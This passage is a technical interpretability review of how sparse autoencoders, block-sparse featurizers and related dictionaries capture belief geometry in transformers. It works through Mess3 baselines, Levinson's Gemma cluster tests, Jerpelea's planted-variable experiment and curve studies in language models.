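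The best cluster, with an R² of 0.893, doesn't look like compact capture. Levinson shows two of its latents. One fires near the top corner of all three Mess3 triangles and near the centre of both Bloch Walk discs. The other fires near the bottom corners of the triangles and around the rims of the discs. The two latents cover complementary regions, as tiles do, and each seems to respond to a combination of processes instead of the one its cluster matches. Other latents in the cluster may be more specific, however.

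### What the last token alone would score

Judging an R² of 0.893 requires knowing what a much cruder dictionary would score. The following calculation, which is not from any of the papers, scores a dictionary that records only the latest sub-token of one Mess3 process. Let a be the emission accuracy, the probability that a state emits its own token.

The dictionary can output only one vector for each sub-token, and the best choice is the average of all the beliefs that follow it. An ideal observer's beliefs are correct on average. The three states are equally common, so the average belief in the state matching the sub-token is a, and in each of the others it is (1 − a)/2. The squared distance from this average to the centre of the triangle is

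(a − 1/3)² + 2((1 − a)/2 − 1/3)² = (3/2)(a − 1/3)²

This is the variance that the last token accounts for. The total variance of the beliefs is largest when the observer is always certain, in which case every belief is at a corner. A corner has a squared distance of 2/3 from the centre, so the total can't exceed 2/3. Dividing one by the other gives a lower bound on the score:

R² ≥ (3/2)(a − 1/3)² / (2/3) = ((3a − 1)/2)²

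The bound doesn't depend on how often the hidden state changes. The real score is higher because an observer of Mess3 is never certain of the hidden state, which keeps the total variance below 2/3. The table gives the bound and an estimate of the real score for the three parameter pairs that Levinson used, with a read as the emission accuracy and x as the probability of moving to each of the other two states.

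| a | x | Lower bound | Estimated score from the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.075 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Any comparison of these figures with Levinson's is conditional until someone checks two points in the published code. The first is the definition of a. The table follows the usual convention. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* defines a and x the same way, and the first pair then gives the standard Mess3 of Shai and colleagues. But Levinson's appendix describes a as the probability of staying in the same state. The second is which of the three scores belongs to which pair, which Levinson's paper doesn't say.

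On the usual convention, the order doesn't matter much. The lowest of the three estimated scores for the last token alone is 0.80, so the clusters that scored 0.719 and 0.314 did worse than that baseline, whichever pairs they belong to. The cluster that scored 0.893 did better only if its process is the one with a = 0.85.

If a is instead the probability of staying put, x presumably sets the probability of emitting a wrong token. The emission accuracies would then be 0.95, 0.925 and 0.90, and the lowest bound would be 0.72. The two weaker clusters would still fall short, although 0.719 would only narrowly miss the bound.

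A cluster that scores below this baseline could still contain some information about earlier tokens if it represents the last token badly. A process's latents may also be spread across several clusters, in which case a regression on all 256 latents would give a higher score. But these scores aren't evidence that the clusters hold the fractal, because a dictionary with three fixed outputs and no fractal structure could match or beat most of them.

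High scores wouldn't show whether a dictionary captures the fractal either, because the fractal's detail accounts for so little of the variance. When a is 0.95, a dictionary could raise its R² from 0.98 to 0.99 by adding detail at one scale, even while losing it at all the others.

A more informative score would compare only beliefs that share the same recent tokens. One would subtract the average belief for each last token, measure how much of the remaining variance the dictionary explains, and then repeat this for the last two tokens, the last three, and so on. A dictionary that encodes only the last token would score zero at the first step. The number of tokens at which a better dictionary's score drops to zero would show how many levels of the fractal it captures.

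## Replacing single directions with subspaces or regions

An ordinary SAE has to represent a belief plane with separate latents, and nothing in its training groups them. Several newer dictionaries use larger units, such as a subspace or a region with its own local directions, and one such unit could represent an entire belief set. The calculations that apply these methods to beliefs and the small worked examples are original to this reference.

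### Block-sparse featurizers

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) starts from Bhalla and colleagues' model, in which an activation is the sum of one point from each of a few curved sets, or factors. It also assumes that each factor lies in a subspace of only b dimensions, so the factor's span dimension matters rather than its intrinsic dimension.

The dictionary then consists of blocks, which are groups of b decoder directions that switch on or off together. If z₁ is the list of b coefficients for the first block and D₁ contains its directions, the reconstruction is

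x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

with most of the lists equal to zero.

The penalty follows from the model. Suppose that each block is active with probability q, independently of the others, and that an active block's coefficients are equally likely to lie anywhere in a b-dimensional ball of volume V. The activation also contains Gaussian noise with variance σ². Fel and colleagues prove that the most probable code minimises

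½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), where λ = σ² ln(V(1 − q)/q).

Once a block is active, using all of its dimensions adds nothing to the penalty, so there is no reason to approximate part of a circle with a single direction. An SAE's penalty counts every direction separately, so Fel and colleagues regard tiling as the predictable result of using an SAE on multidimensional factors.

The choice of basis within a block is arbitrary. Rotating the directions and the coefficients together gives the same reconstruction, so the penalty should depend only on something that rotation leaves unchanged, which is the length of the coefficient list, or the block's norm. Finding the best set of blocks exactly is intractable in general, and the paper offers three approximations, all of which select blocks by their norms:

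- The vanilla version computes the coefficients with a linear encoder and keeps the k blocks with the largest norms.
- The Grassmannian version selects blocks in the same way, but makes the directions within each block perpendicular and of unit length. Its encoder is the decoder's transpose, multiplied by one learned scale factor.
- The Group Lasso version learns a threshold θ for each block. It sets a block to zero if its norm is below θ and shortens it by θ otherwise, and its loss includes the sum of the norms.

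None of them uses ReLU, which would make the coefficients non-negative and confine each block to a cone. With signed coefficients, two directions in a block can span a whole belief plane, while an ordinary SAE needs three latents to cover it.

### Tests on artificial data and image models

Fel and colleagues first tested the three versions on artificial activations with 128 factors in 128 dimensions. Half of the factors were line segments, and the rest came from seven shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The factors' spans add up to about 237 dimensions, so the subspaces had to overlap. Each activation was the sum of points from four factors, without noise.

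For each factor, they found the block whose firing best predicted the factor's presence, and measured how much of the factor's variance that block reconstructed. The three versions averaged an R² between 0.93 and 0.97. An oracle given the active subspaces scored 0.99. A TopK SAE scored only about 0.53, even though it could use as many directions for each factor as the factor has dimensions.

The difference is large, but the data matched the featurizers' assumptions exactly. The best vanilla version kept four blocks active, matching the number of factors in each activation. The test shows that training can find the right blocks when the assumptions hold, which was not guaranteed, but it is not evidence that real activations have this form.

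InceptionV1, an older image classifier, gives better evidence about real activations. Its early layers contain neurons that each detect curves in a narrow range of orientations. SAE latents divide up the orientations in the same way, but more finely. A single 16-dimensional block stayed active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole loop of orientations.

The loop is more complex than a circle. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, one component of the block's output completes one cycle, another completes two and a third completes three. These components hold 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, respectively. Each lies in its own plane, so capturing most of the variance of this one-dimensional loop takes about six dimensions. When Fel and colleagues gave the same block a pure circle plus noise of matching strength, the second and third components each held only 0.04% of the variance,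 so noise doesn't explain them.

Blocks can also affect what a network does. In the image generator SDXL, moving a "pretzel" block to different points in its subspace produced differently shaped pretzels.

### How many dimensions a block uses

Reconstruction always improves with larger blocks, so Fel and colleagues compared block sizes by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to within a set error. The total includes the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, their coefficients, and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed for the dictionary.

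Most of the saving in bits comes from the first part. Choosing 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same directions would have to choose 24 out of 12,288, which takes about 247 bits. Larger blocks leave less error but need more coefficients, so an intermediate size can use the fewest bits overall.

On DINOv3, a large image model, the Grassmannian version's descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions, and every block size above one gave shorter descriptions than single directions. The evidence for blocks is weaker for the vanilla version, where the best block size was one (an ordinary direction), two or three, depending on the setting.

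The main comparison allowed an error of 20% of the variance, because errors of that size barely affected image classification and segmentation. That tolerance would be far too lenient for a belief set. A dictionary that records only the latest token of Mess3 already explains about 80% of the variance in the beliefs, so the tolerance would not distinguish a fractal from three points. Fel and colleagues found similar results at stricter tolerances, down to 1%.

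In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun also measured how many dimensions each block used. Their main measure, the stable rank, is the total variance of a block's coefficients divided by the variance along the strongest direction. For example, variances of 4, 3 and 1 give a stable rank of 8/4 = 2. For DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off between two and four, even for blocks of 16 dimensions. They suggest that this may reflect the three-dimensional scenes that images depict, but they don't consider the number final.

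The figure depends heavily on the measure. The paper also reports the effective rank, which is based on how evenly the variance is spread over the directions. In 16-dimensional blocks, it was about 60% to 66% of the maximum for the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, or roughly ten dimensions. The two measures can disagree because one strong direction greatly lowers the stable rank. If one direction has a variance of 1 and 15 others have 0.13 each, the stable rank is about 3 and the effective rank about 11. Two to four dimensions therefore fairly describes where most of the variance lies, but a block may hold detail in many more.

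Like PCA, neither measure can tell a fractal from a disc. Both equal two for Mess3.

### Regions and experts

A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) divides activation space into overlapping regions instead of adding up subspaces. It assumes that each activation comes from one region k and has the form

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise,

where μ_k is the region's centre, W_k contains a few local directions, and z follows a Gaussian distribution. For a given activation, the model computes the probability that each region produced it. These probabilities form a kind of belief, but about the regions and not about the hidden states of the process that generated the text.

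*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen et al., 2026) trained MFAs with about 1,000 to 32,000 regions on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with ten local directions per region. Some regions covered a broad topic such as films, while others covered a single word in different contexts. Larger concepts often extended over several regions. Among 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. The regions still tile the space, but there are fewer of them, and each is more informative because it has its own coordinates.

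Those coordinates can matter when researchers edit a model's activations to change its answers. Removing the local directions cut the score from 80% to 39% on a task about the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, though the centres alone were enough to control facts such as the continent a city is in.

An MFA is trained to maximise the probability density it assigns to the activations, which is a problem for fractal belief sets because fitting smaller regions keeps raising this density. A typical region of width s contains a share of about s^D of the points, where D is the information dimension, and has an area of about s². The density is therefore about s^(D−2), and halving s raises the log density by (2 − D) ln 2. This gain is zero for an evenly filled triangle, where D = 2, but at least 0.97 for Mess3, where D is at most about 0.6. Given enough regions, an MFA should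 therefore keep dividing the Mess3 set until its regions are as small as the noise, even though one region with two local directions could span the whole plane.

MFAs also have trouble with activations that are sums of several factors. In the artificial test by Fel and colleagues, an MFA had an R² of only 0.38 per factor, because it models each activation as coming from a single region. Its probabilities express uncertainty about which region that is, and averaging the candidates doesn't produce their sum. Adding up the best-fitting subspaces raised the score to 0.88. The learned subspaces were therefore useful, although adding them contradicts the MFA's single-region assumption.

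SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026 for finding curved sets in language models, is closer to a block-sparse featurizer. Fel and colleagues describe an encoder that applies a nonlinearity related to ReLU and divides the result among many experts. Each expert compresses its share into a few coordinates, and only the experts with the largest norms across a batch of inputs contribute to the reconstruction. The method relies on each shape fitting in one expert's small bottleneck. SMixAE scored 0.71 on the artificial data. Removing the nonlinearity and selecting experts separately for each input raised the score to 0.85, still below the block-sparse versions.

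### Quadratic latents

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) defines each latent as the product of two linear functions of the activation x, (l·x)(r·x). The autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of coordinates of x instead of x itself. Weighted sums of these latents are quadratic functions of x, so they can respond to regions bounded by ellipsoids or other quadratic surfaces. An algebraic shortcut allows the loss to be computed without building the full table of products.

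Dooms and Gauderis trained these autoencoders on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They combined latents that interacted strongly, took the three most important directions of each combination, and plotted the activations along them. About half of the roughly 50 plots they inspected showed nonlinear structure. In one of the most striking, different uses of the word "new" formed a triangle. The triangle is a reason to look for a belief over three alternatives, but three kinds of context could produce the same shape even if the model held no such belief.

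*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that learns the combinations during training. On Qwen 3.5, five dimensions were enough to describe most of these composite latents well. But when the autoencoder could combine directions freely, nearly all its latents used many dimensions, so the low dimension count partly reflects the limit on combining them. Autoencoders with slightly different sparsity penalties agreed above 90% on the overall subspace but only 15% to 50% on individual latents.

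Dooms and colleagues argue that one composite latent can capture any set that lies in the span of its directions, so a latent with two directions would be enough for a circle. Such a latent can identify the circle's plane, but its activation is a single number. If the circle is centred on zero and the latent weights both directions equally, that number is the same at every point. Finding a position on the circle requires projecting the original activation onto the latent's directions, as Dooms and colleagues do for their plots.

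Products also lose the sign of x. In a belief triangle centred on zero, the beliefs (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/6, 5/12, 5/12) are opposite points, so their products are identical, although state A is the most likely state in the first and the least likely in the second. The off-centre triangle in Qwen3 suggests that the activations may also contain a constant offset, which would remove the ambiguity.

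### A belief set inside one block

None of the main experiments in these papers uses a known belief set, so we have to infer from the design of blocks how they would handle one.

A block with two directions should easily capture a single Mess3 belief. It reconstructs every point of the plane, whether or not the points form a fractal, and its two coordinates give each point's position. Any rotation of the coordinates works equally well, so they don't correspond to the hidden states. Finding the corners of the triangle therefore takes a separate step, such as the archetypal analysis that Levinson used.

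Selecting blocks by norm is more of a concern. Fel and colleagues interpret a block's norm as how strongly a concept is present. If zero is at the centre of the triangle, the norm of a belief block instead measures the observer's confidence. An uncertain belief has a small norm, so its block is the first to be dropped when more than k blocks are active. The Group Lasso version would collapse every belief within θ of the centre to a single point. A dictionary could therefore reproduce the outer part of a belief set well but leave a hole in the middle. Giving the block a third direction for a constant offset would prevent this, because its norm would then never be small.

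Beliefs over many states can need much larger blocks. In the earlier example of a bump-shaped belief on a ring of 50 states, a more precise belief has a narrower bump and needs more dimensions in practice. If the bump has a standard deviation of five states, the components that complete one, two and three cycles around the ring hold more than 99% of the variance, so six dimensions are enough. If the standard deviation is one state, it takes 18 dimensions to capture 90% of the variance.

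All blocks in a block-sparse featurizer have the same maximum size. Blocks large enough for the narrow bump would be larger than necessary for most other features, but with four-dimensional blocks, it would take several to represent the ring. Either several blocks would be active at every point, or each would cover one stretch of the ring, which would still be tiling, but with larger tiles.

### Factors that are always active

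Block sparsity can only separate factors that are sometimes absent. In the network that Shai and colleagues trained on five processes, all five beliefs are present at every token, so block sparsity cannot separate them, even though their planes are nearly perpendicular.

The formula for λ suggests a problem with factors that are nearly always present. For a two-dimensional ball of radius 1, V is about 3.14 and λ becomes negative once q is above 0.76, so a model fitted to such factors would reward active blocks instead of penalising them.

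Suppose the beliefs of two Mess3 processes have coordinates (u₁, u₂) and (v₁, v₂) in perpendicular planes, with the u₁ and v₁ axes each pointing towards a corner. The correct dictionary has the blocks (u₁, u₂) and (v₁, v₂), while a scrambled dictionary has the blocks (u₁, v₁) and (u₂, v₂). If both blocks are active, both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly with the same number of blocks, so they have the same loss.

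Reducing k favours the scrambled dictionary over the correct one. Suppose only one block can be active, and both observers are certain, so that each belief is at a corner of its triangle. The two correct blocks always have equal norms, so dropping either loses half of the variance. The scrambled blocks usually have unequal norms, and dropping the smaller one loses only 28% on average. With the actual frequencies of three-token strings in Mess3, the losses are about 40% for the correct blocks and 27% for the scrambled ones. The Group Lasso penalty also favours the scrambled dictionary, at least when both observers are certain. If each corner has norm 1, the sum of the block norms averages 1.90 for the scrambled dictionary and 2 for the correct one.

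Larger blocks can also give a wrong answer by merging separate beliefs. A four-dimensional block can hold both beliefs and replaces two active blocks with one, so a penalty on the number of active blocks favours merging them. A 16-dimensional block could hold all ten dimensions of the five-process network and reconstruct the beliefs perfectly, but it would not show how they divide into five.

The score that Fel and colleagues used on artificial data also doesn't work here. It matches each factor to the block whose firing best predicts whether the factor is present, which is impossible if the factor is always present. A test on beliefs would have to compare the subspaces directly, for example by measuring the angles between each block and each true plane.

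This doesn't rule out blocks for language models, where many beliefs may matter only some of the time, as a belief about who is speaking doesn't matter in a recipe. If zero is at the centre of the belief triangle, a process also looks absent whenever the observer has no information about it. But Fel and colleagues themselves suspect that block sparsity would suit language poorly.

Independence could also separate the planes, and it doesn't require any factor to be absent. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* introduces neighbor distance minimization, which learns subspaces without labels, and reports that many of them are interpretable. As the name suggests, the method looks for subspaces in which points have close neighbours.

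The low dimension of a fractal could help such a method. The points in a correct Mess3 plane have an information dimension of about 0.6. A scrambled plane combines one coordinate from each of two independent processes, so their dimensions add up to about 1.2. For N points with dimension D, the distance to the nearest neighbour is typically around N^(−1/D) times the width of the set. With 100 points, this is about 1/2,000 of the width in the correct plane and 1/50 in the scrambled one. Noise would increase the smaller distance, but the two could easily still differ tenfold.

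The five-process network could test both approaches, because its true planes are known. Experimenters could also give each process marked pauses, in which it emits uninformative tokens before restarting from a random state. A pause would put the belief at the centre of its triangle, where its norm is zero. If block-sparse featurizers recovered the planes when pauses were common but scrambled or merged them when there were no pauses, constant activity would be the cause of the failure. Neighbour distances should separate the planes in both cases.

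## Searching a language model for belief geometry

Nobody knows the true belief set of a language model, so researchers can search the model for shapes that might be beliefs and test whether those shapes help predict its output. Or they can control the hidden variable themselves, by choosing the task or planting the variable in the text.

### Candidate simplexes in Gemma 2 9B

Levinson searched layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, using a public JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 latents, about 68 of which fire on a typical token. K-subspace clustering, which Levinson had tried on the five-process network, sorted the decoder directions into 512 groups in one run and 768 in another. For each promising group, Levinson computed the group's part of the reconstruction at every position in a sample of web text where one of its latents fired, then used AANet to fit simplexes with two to seven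 corners to these vectors.

Thirteen groups passed the screening, 11 with three corners and two with four. Each has 4 to 26 latents. As a control, Levinson divided the latents at random into groups of the same sizes and screened those too. Only three random groups passed, and these became the null clusters.

The gap between 13 and 3 is weaker evidence than it looks. K-subspace clustering groups directions that share a low-dimensional subspace, and random groups don't share one. The real groups were therefore more likely to pass any screening for low-dimensional shapes, whether or not they encode beliefs.

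### Do the coordinates predict better than one latent?

Levinson designed the main test to rule out tiling artifacts. It uses the 50 tokens whose log probabilities varied most across the samples. For each token, one linear model predicts the log probability from the coordinates, and a separate linear model for each latent predicts it from that latent's activation alone. The coordinates count as the better predictor if their model has a higher R² on held-out samples than the best single-latent model. A Wilcoxon test, which ranks the paired differences, combines the 50 comparisons into one p-value.

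Levinson ran the test on samples near the corners and again on samples from the interior. The table lists the five candidates that passed at least once, along with the null clusters. It also gives the scores from a separate steering test.

| Cluster | Latents | Tokens won near corners | Tokens won in interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% (pass) | 100% (pass) | Not eligible |
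| 512_229 | 22 | 100% (pass) | 58% (pass) | Not eligible |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% (pass) | Not eligible |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% (pass) | Not eligible |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% (pass) | 16% | 0.419 |
| 512_138 (null) | 51 | 0% | 0% | 0.358 |
| 512_345 (null) | 47 | 6% | 0% | 0.150 |
| 768_310 (null) | 17 | 22% | 0% | 0.272 |

Levinson treats the score of five to zero as the central result, but the paper is inconsistent about the zero. According to the caption of its results table, one null cluster passed on interior samples. But the main text reports none passing, and the table lists a p-value of 1.00 for all three null clusters on those samples, so the caption is probably wrong.

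Even if it is, three null clusters are too few to show that real clusters pass more often. If passing had nothing to do with whether a cluster was real, all five passes would still fall among the 13 real ones 29% of the time. (The paper doesn't include this calculation or the other checks on Levinson's results below.) The tiny p-values don't solve this problem, because they describe differences between tokens within one cluster. Winning all 50 tokens gives a p-value just under 10⁻¹⁵, the smallest the test can produce, but that value is valid only if the tokens are independent. Here they come from the same samples of text, and many of their probabilities probably rise and fall together.

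It is also unclear whether passing the test is evidence of belief geometry. The test compares three barycentric coordinates, which amount to two free numbers, with a single latent, so any two-dimensional quantity should pass. For example, if a group of latents encoded both the language of a text and whether it was a question, two numbers would predict the next token better than one, even though the latents didn't encode a belief.

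A cluster may not need two dimensions to pass. AANet computes its coordinates with a nonlinear encoder, so they can follow a curved relationship between one latent's activation and the log probability, which a straight line would miss. This may be partly true of cluster 512_229. At two of its three corners, the same latent supplies 100% of the cluster's activity, rounded to the nearest percent, so those corners must differ mainly in how strongly that latent fires.

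The test is strict in other respects. It can use a different single latent for each token, which favours the latents. It could also miss real beliefs, because a belief averages probabilities, not their logarithms. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5 in one hidden state and 0.001 in another. An observer evenly split between the two states should give it a probability of about 0.25, but a model linear in the log probability gives 0.022.

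Comparing the coordinates with the two best latents, or with two principal components of the same cluster, would remove the advantage the coordinates get from having more numbers. One could test for beliefs specifically by checking whether the predictions at interior points are weighted averages of the predictions at the corners. This is harder in natural text than in Mess3 because the prediction at a corner also depends on the rest of the context.

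### Cluster 768_596

Levinson singles out cluster 768_596, which has six latents and three corners. A language model that read samples from near each corner described them as third-person, first-person and second-person text. Near the corners, the coordinates had a mean R² of 0.269, compared with 0.217 for the best latent.

In the interior, the coordinates predicted nothing. Their mean R² was −0.003, compared with 0.093 for the best latent. This is a serious problem for interpreting the cluster as a belief, because the interior is where an observer would be unsure which kind of text it was reading.

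At each corner, a single latent supplies between 97% and 100% of the cluster's activity. This could be compact capture, with one latent per hidden state. It could also come from three unrelated latents that rarely fire together, since their activations would lie along three separate rays and AANet could put a corner on each. The failure in the interior favours the second explanation.

The automatic labels for these three latents also have little to do with grammatical person. They mention programming terms, charitable donations and conversational phrases. This mismatch isn't decisive, though. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a study of how open models count characters, found that automatic labels often miss what a latent does in the computation.

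Another reason to doubt the second-person corner is that a classifier given the three descriptions rarely recognised text from near it (accuracy 0.069), although 78% of the near-corner samples came from there. Levinson calls it a "phantom vertex" that probably represents a common default state. Without it, the cluster is mostly a contrast between two kinds of text, which an ordinary linear feature could represent.

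### Steering towards a corner

Levinson tested whether the shapes affect Gemma's behaviour by pushing activations towards a chosen corner and letting Gemma continue the text. Another language model then judged whether the continuation matched that corner's description. The published scores are the best of nine combinations of method and strength.

Eight real clusters had descriptions clear enough for this test. They scored between 0.118 and 0.419, and the null clusters scored between 0.150 and 0.358. Only 768_596 did better than the best null cluster, so Levinson doesn't count the other steering scores as evidence.

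Levinson gives weight to the fact that only cluster 768_596 did well in both prediction and steering. But the other four clusters that passed the prediction test weren't eligible for steering, so they couldn't have done well in both. Even if the steering scores were random, 768_596 would have had a 1 in 11 chance of scoring highest. Its best results were on the contrast between third and first person, with success rates of 0.667 in one direction and 0.429 in the other. This suggests that the contrast is real, but not that the model represents a belief over three states.

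Cluster 512_181 is a better candidate on prediction alone. Its coordinates had the higher R² for every token in both versions of the test, with a mean of 0.612 against 0.539 near the corners and 0.235 against 0.160 in the interior. But nobody has a convincing description of what the cluster represents. Levinson suggests that it could be a real variable that is hard to name from short samples, or that its 26 latents could combine several distinctions.

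Levinson calls the results preliminary and thinks that the main obstacle is the lack of text with reliable labels for the hidden variable.

### A variable planted in ordinary text

Jerpelea's experiment comes closer to providing such text. A hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring influenced Gemma 2 2B as it wrote 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. At each token, the variable stays in its current state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves to one of the two neighbouring states, so it spends about 20 tokens in a state on average.

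Jerpelea made Gemma reprocess the visible text without any nudge before each new token, so earlier nudges could affect later tokens only through the words already written. This makes it possible to compute the exact belief with the usual update rule. The entry of T(x) for a move from state i to state j is the probability of that move multiplied by the probability that Gemma gives to token x when nudged in direction j.

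The transformer that learned from this text had 110 million parameters and no access to Gemma's probabilities. A linear probe on its best layer identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. For the control network, whose training text let the variable jump to any other state, the figure was 52%. The gap in R² was similar, 0.49 against 0.41.

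Jerpelea attributes the gap to the trained network having learned which states follow which. In support of this, the two networks did equally well on the part of each document before the variable's first move, where having learned the ring helps little.

Jerpelea didn't train a dictionary on this network. Doing so would be a useful test, because the setup combines realistic text with a known belief over more than three states. The dictionary's score would need to be compared with the probe's R² of 0.49, since the network itself represents the belief only roughly.

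### Beliefs and concepts

In this experiment, the belief geometry has a point for every context, whereas the concept geometry has only eight points, one for each state. Jerpelea located each concept point by averaging the activations of all the tokens written in that state.

In a regular simplex, every corner is equally far from every other, so no state has neighbours. If a network instead put the eight corners on a circle in a plane, neighbouring states would be close together, but many beliefs would become indistinguishable. For example, an even split between states 1 and 5 and an even split between states 3 and 7 would both land at the centre. A dictionary could therefore capture a ring of concepts perfectly without capturing beliefs about them, and this limitation also applies to the SAE results on weekdays, colours and years.

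When Jerpelea averaged the activations over all tokens, the eight points formed a clear ring in the right order, but Jerpelea recognised that this could be an artifact. Just after a move, the activations may still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and this would pull the averages for neighbouring states together.

Jerpelea therefore repeated the analysis using only tokens from before the first move. The ring disappeared from the two leading principal components, so Jerpelea searched for it directly by fitting

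m_i ≈ u cos(2πi/8) + v sin(2πi/8)

where m_i is the average for state i, measured from the centre of all eight, and u and v are any two directions. The fit explained 38% of the variance between the averages. There are 2,520 ways to arrange eight states around a ring, and the true arrangement fitted best of all. In the control networks, it ranked near the middle.

The ranking is strong evidence that the order is real, but the ring is a small part of the geometry. For any eight points, a fit of this kind explains exactly 2/7 of the variance, or about 29%, when averaged over all 2,520 arrangements. The paper doesn't report this average. The true order explains only about nine percentage points more.

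The ring might also be a by-product of the beliefs. Even before the first move, an ideal observer reading text from state 3 can't be sure that the variable hasn't just moved, so it gives some probability to states 2 and 4 and less to state 7. If the activations are a linear function of the belief, the average activation for state 3 will lie slightly towards those of its neighbours, even if the network has no separate representation of a ring. The control network wouldn't show this pattern, because its variable can jump to any state. Using only tokens where the ideal observer is almost certain of the state would remove most of this effect.

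### Inferring the source of a list of numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) controlled the task instead of the training text. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a separate token for each of these numbers, so its next-token probabilities directly show its predicted distribution for the next number. After about 100 numbers, the predicted distribution closely matched the true one.

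The researchers then varied the source and plotted the activations. As the mean changed from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a smooth curve. As the standard deviation changed from 20 to 200, with the mean fixed at 500, they traced a second curve roughly perpendicular to the first. Similar curves appeared in other models.

By this point in the list, the model has enough evidence to estimate the mean and standard deviation fairly confidently. For these two hidden quantities, the curves are therefore closer to concept geometry than to a belief set. They show how confident estimates are arranged, but not what the model does when several values remain plausible.

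No single direction tracks the mean along the whole curve. Nine linear probes, one for each mean, identified the right mean with accuracy 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a probe trained to separate a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 worked only on pairs of nearby means.

#### Linear and curved steering

Sarfati and colleagues next tried to change the model's estimate. They took last-layer activations for a mean of 300 and added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300, aiming for a mean of 500 with the standard deviation still at 100. The mean moved, but the predictions became much more spread out. When they instead moved the activations along a smooth curve through the average activations for intermediate means, the standard deviation stayed close to 100. Following the probe directions in small steps also worked, at least between 300 and 500.

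They conclude that linear steering pushes activations off the surface that the model uses. For beliefs there is another way to look at it. An observer who thought that the source was equally likely to have a mean of 300 or 700 would predict a mean of 500 with a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. Wide predictions are correct for such an observer. So linear steering may take the model away from its confident estimates without producing an impossible belief. (This comparison is not from the paper, and a wide distribution would need two separate peaks to match it fully.)

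The model's own updates also pass through wide predictions. In another experiment, the first 1,000 numbers came from a source with a mean of 300, and the rest from one with a mean of 700. The model's predicted mean soon reached 700, but its predicted standard deviation rose sharply and took about 300 numbers to settle. Steering should therefore follow the curve if the aim is a confident estimate of 500, but not if the aim is to reproduce how the model updates when the evidence changes.

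#### Choosing the ideal observer

The switch also shows that the true belief is hard to define, even in a simple task. Sarfati and colleagues compared the model with an ideal observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one fixed normal distribution. After 1,000 numbers from the new source, that observer's predicted mean would still be only 500. The model adapted far more quickly than this observer would.

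But an observer who expected occasional changes would also adapt quickly, so the mismatch may mean that the researchers assumed the wrong process rather than that the model updates irrationally. When they switched the source back and forth several times, the model adapted faster with each switch, as if it had learned that the source could change. If the belief set is computed from the wrong assumptions, even a perfect dictionary would appear to fail when compared against it.

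Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activations for each combination of mean and standard deviation by adding a shift along one curve to a shift along the other, but the predictions missed the true positions. They did not train a dictionary, but one with separate blocks for the mean and the standard deviation might have the same problem unless the blocks could represent how the two interact.

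### Stories

Ordinary prose gives researchers less control over the evidence. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a language model read stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was on a scale from 0 to 10. Linear probes predicted the ratings from activations recorded when the model had not seen the questions.

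They also measured the distances between the six emotions in both the ratings and the activations. The two sets of distances were highly correlated (r = 0.92), and steering towards an emotion shifted the ratings as expected.

The experiment doesn't establish belief geometry in the sense of the hidden Markov experiments, because the ratings are the model's own answers, not the output of Bayes' rule. A sadness rating of seven could mean a 70% chance that the story is sad, or certainty that it is moderately sad. The distances are between the emotions themselves, so they again describe concepts. The comparison also covers only 15 pairs of emotions, and the researchers measured the distances after reducing the data to a few dimensions.

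### A curve that the model computes with

Gurnee and colleagues' study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku is still the clearest account of how a dictionary captures a curve in a language model. They found that ten latents tile a curve representing the number of characters in the current line, and they worked out how the model uses that curve.

Two interventions first tested whether the model uses its representation of the count. Removing the representation's six-dimensional subspace had a large effect on the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the part of the activation inside the subspace with its average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

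The model detects when a line is nearly full by comparing the current character count with the usual line width, which it represents on a similar curve at earlier line breaks. Certain attention heads rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads then attend strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is almost full. Each head responds most to a different number of remaining characters, and together they give a precise estimate of how many remain.

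The model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary had an area under the curve of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The curve lets the model compare the count with the width by rotating one relative to the other. A single direction for each would not be enough, because the kind of linear comparison attention makes would multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep growing with no natural threshold. The latents can describe the same process, but only through many interactions between count latents and width latents. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work a "complexity tax".

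The researchers still doubt that they could have found the mechanism without the dictionary. They began with only probes and edits and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the count and the line width were separate quantities. They found both through the latents, then studied the curves directly. A tiled dictionary can therefore help researchers discover a shape, even if it describes that shape poorly.

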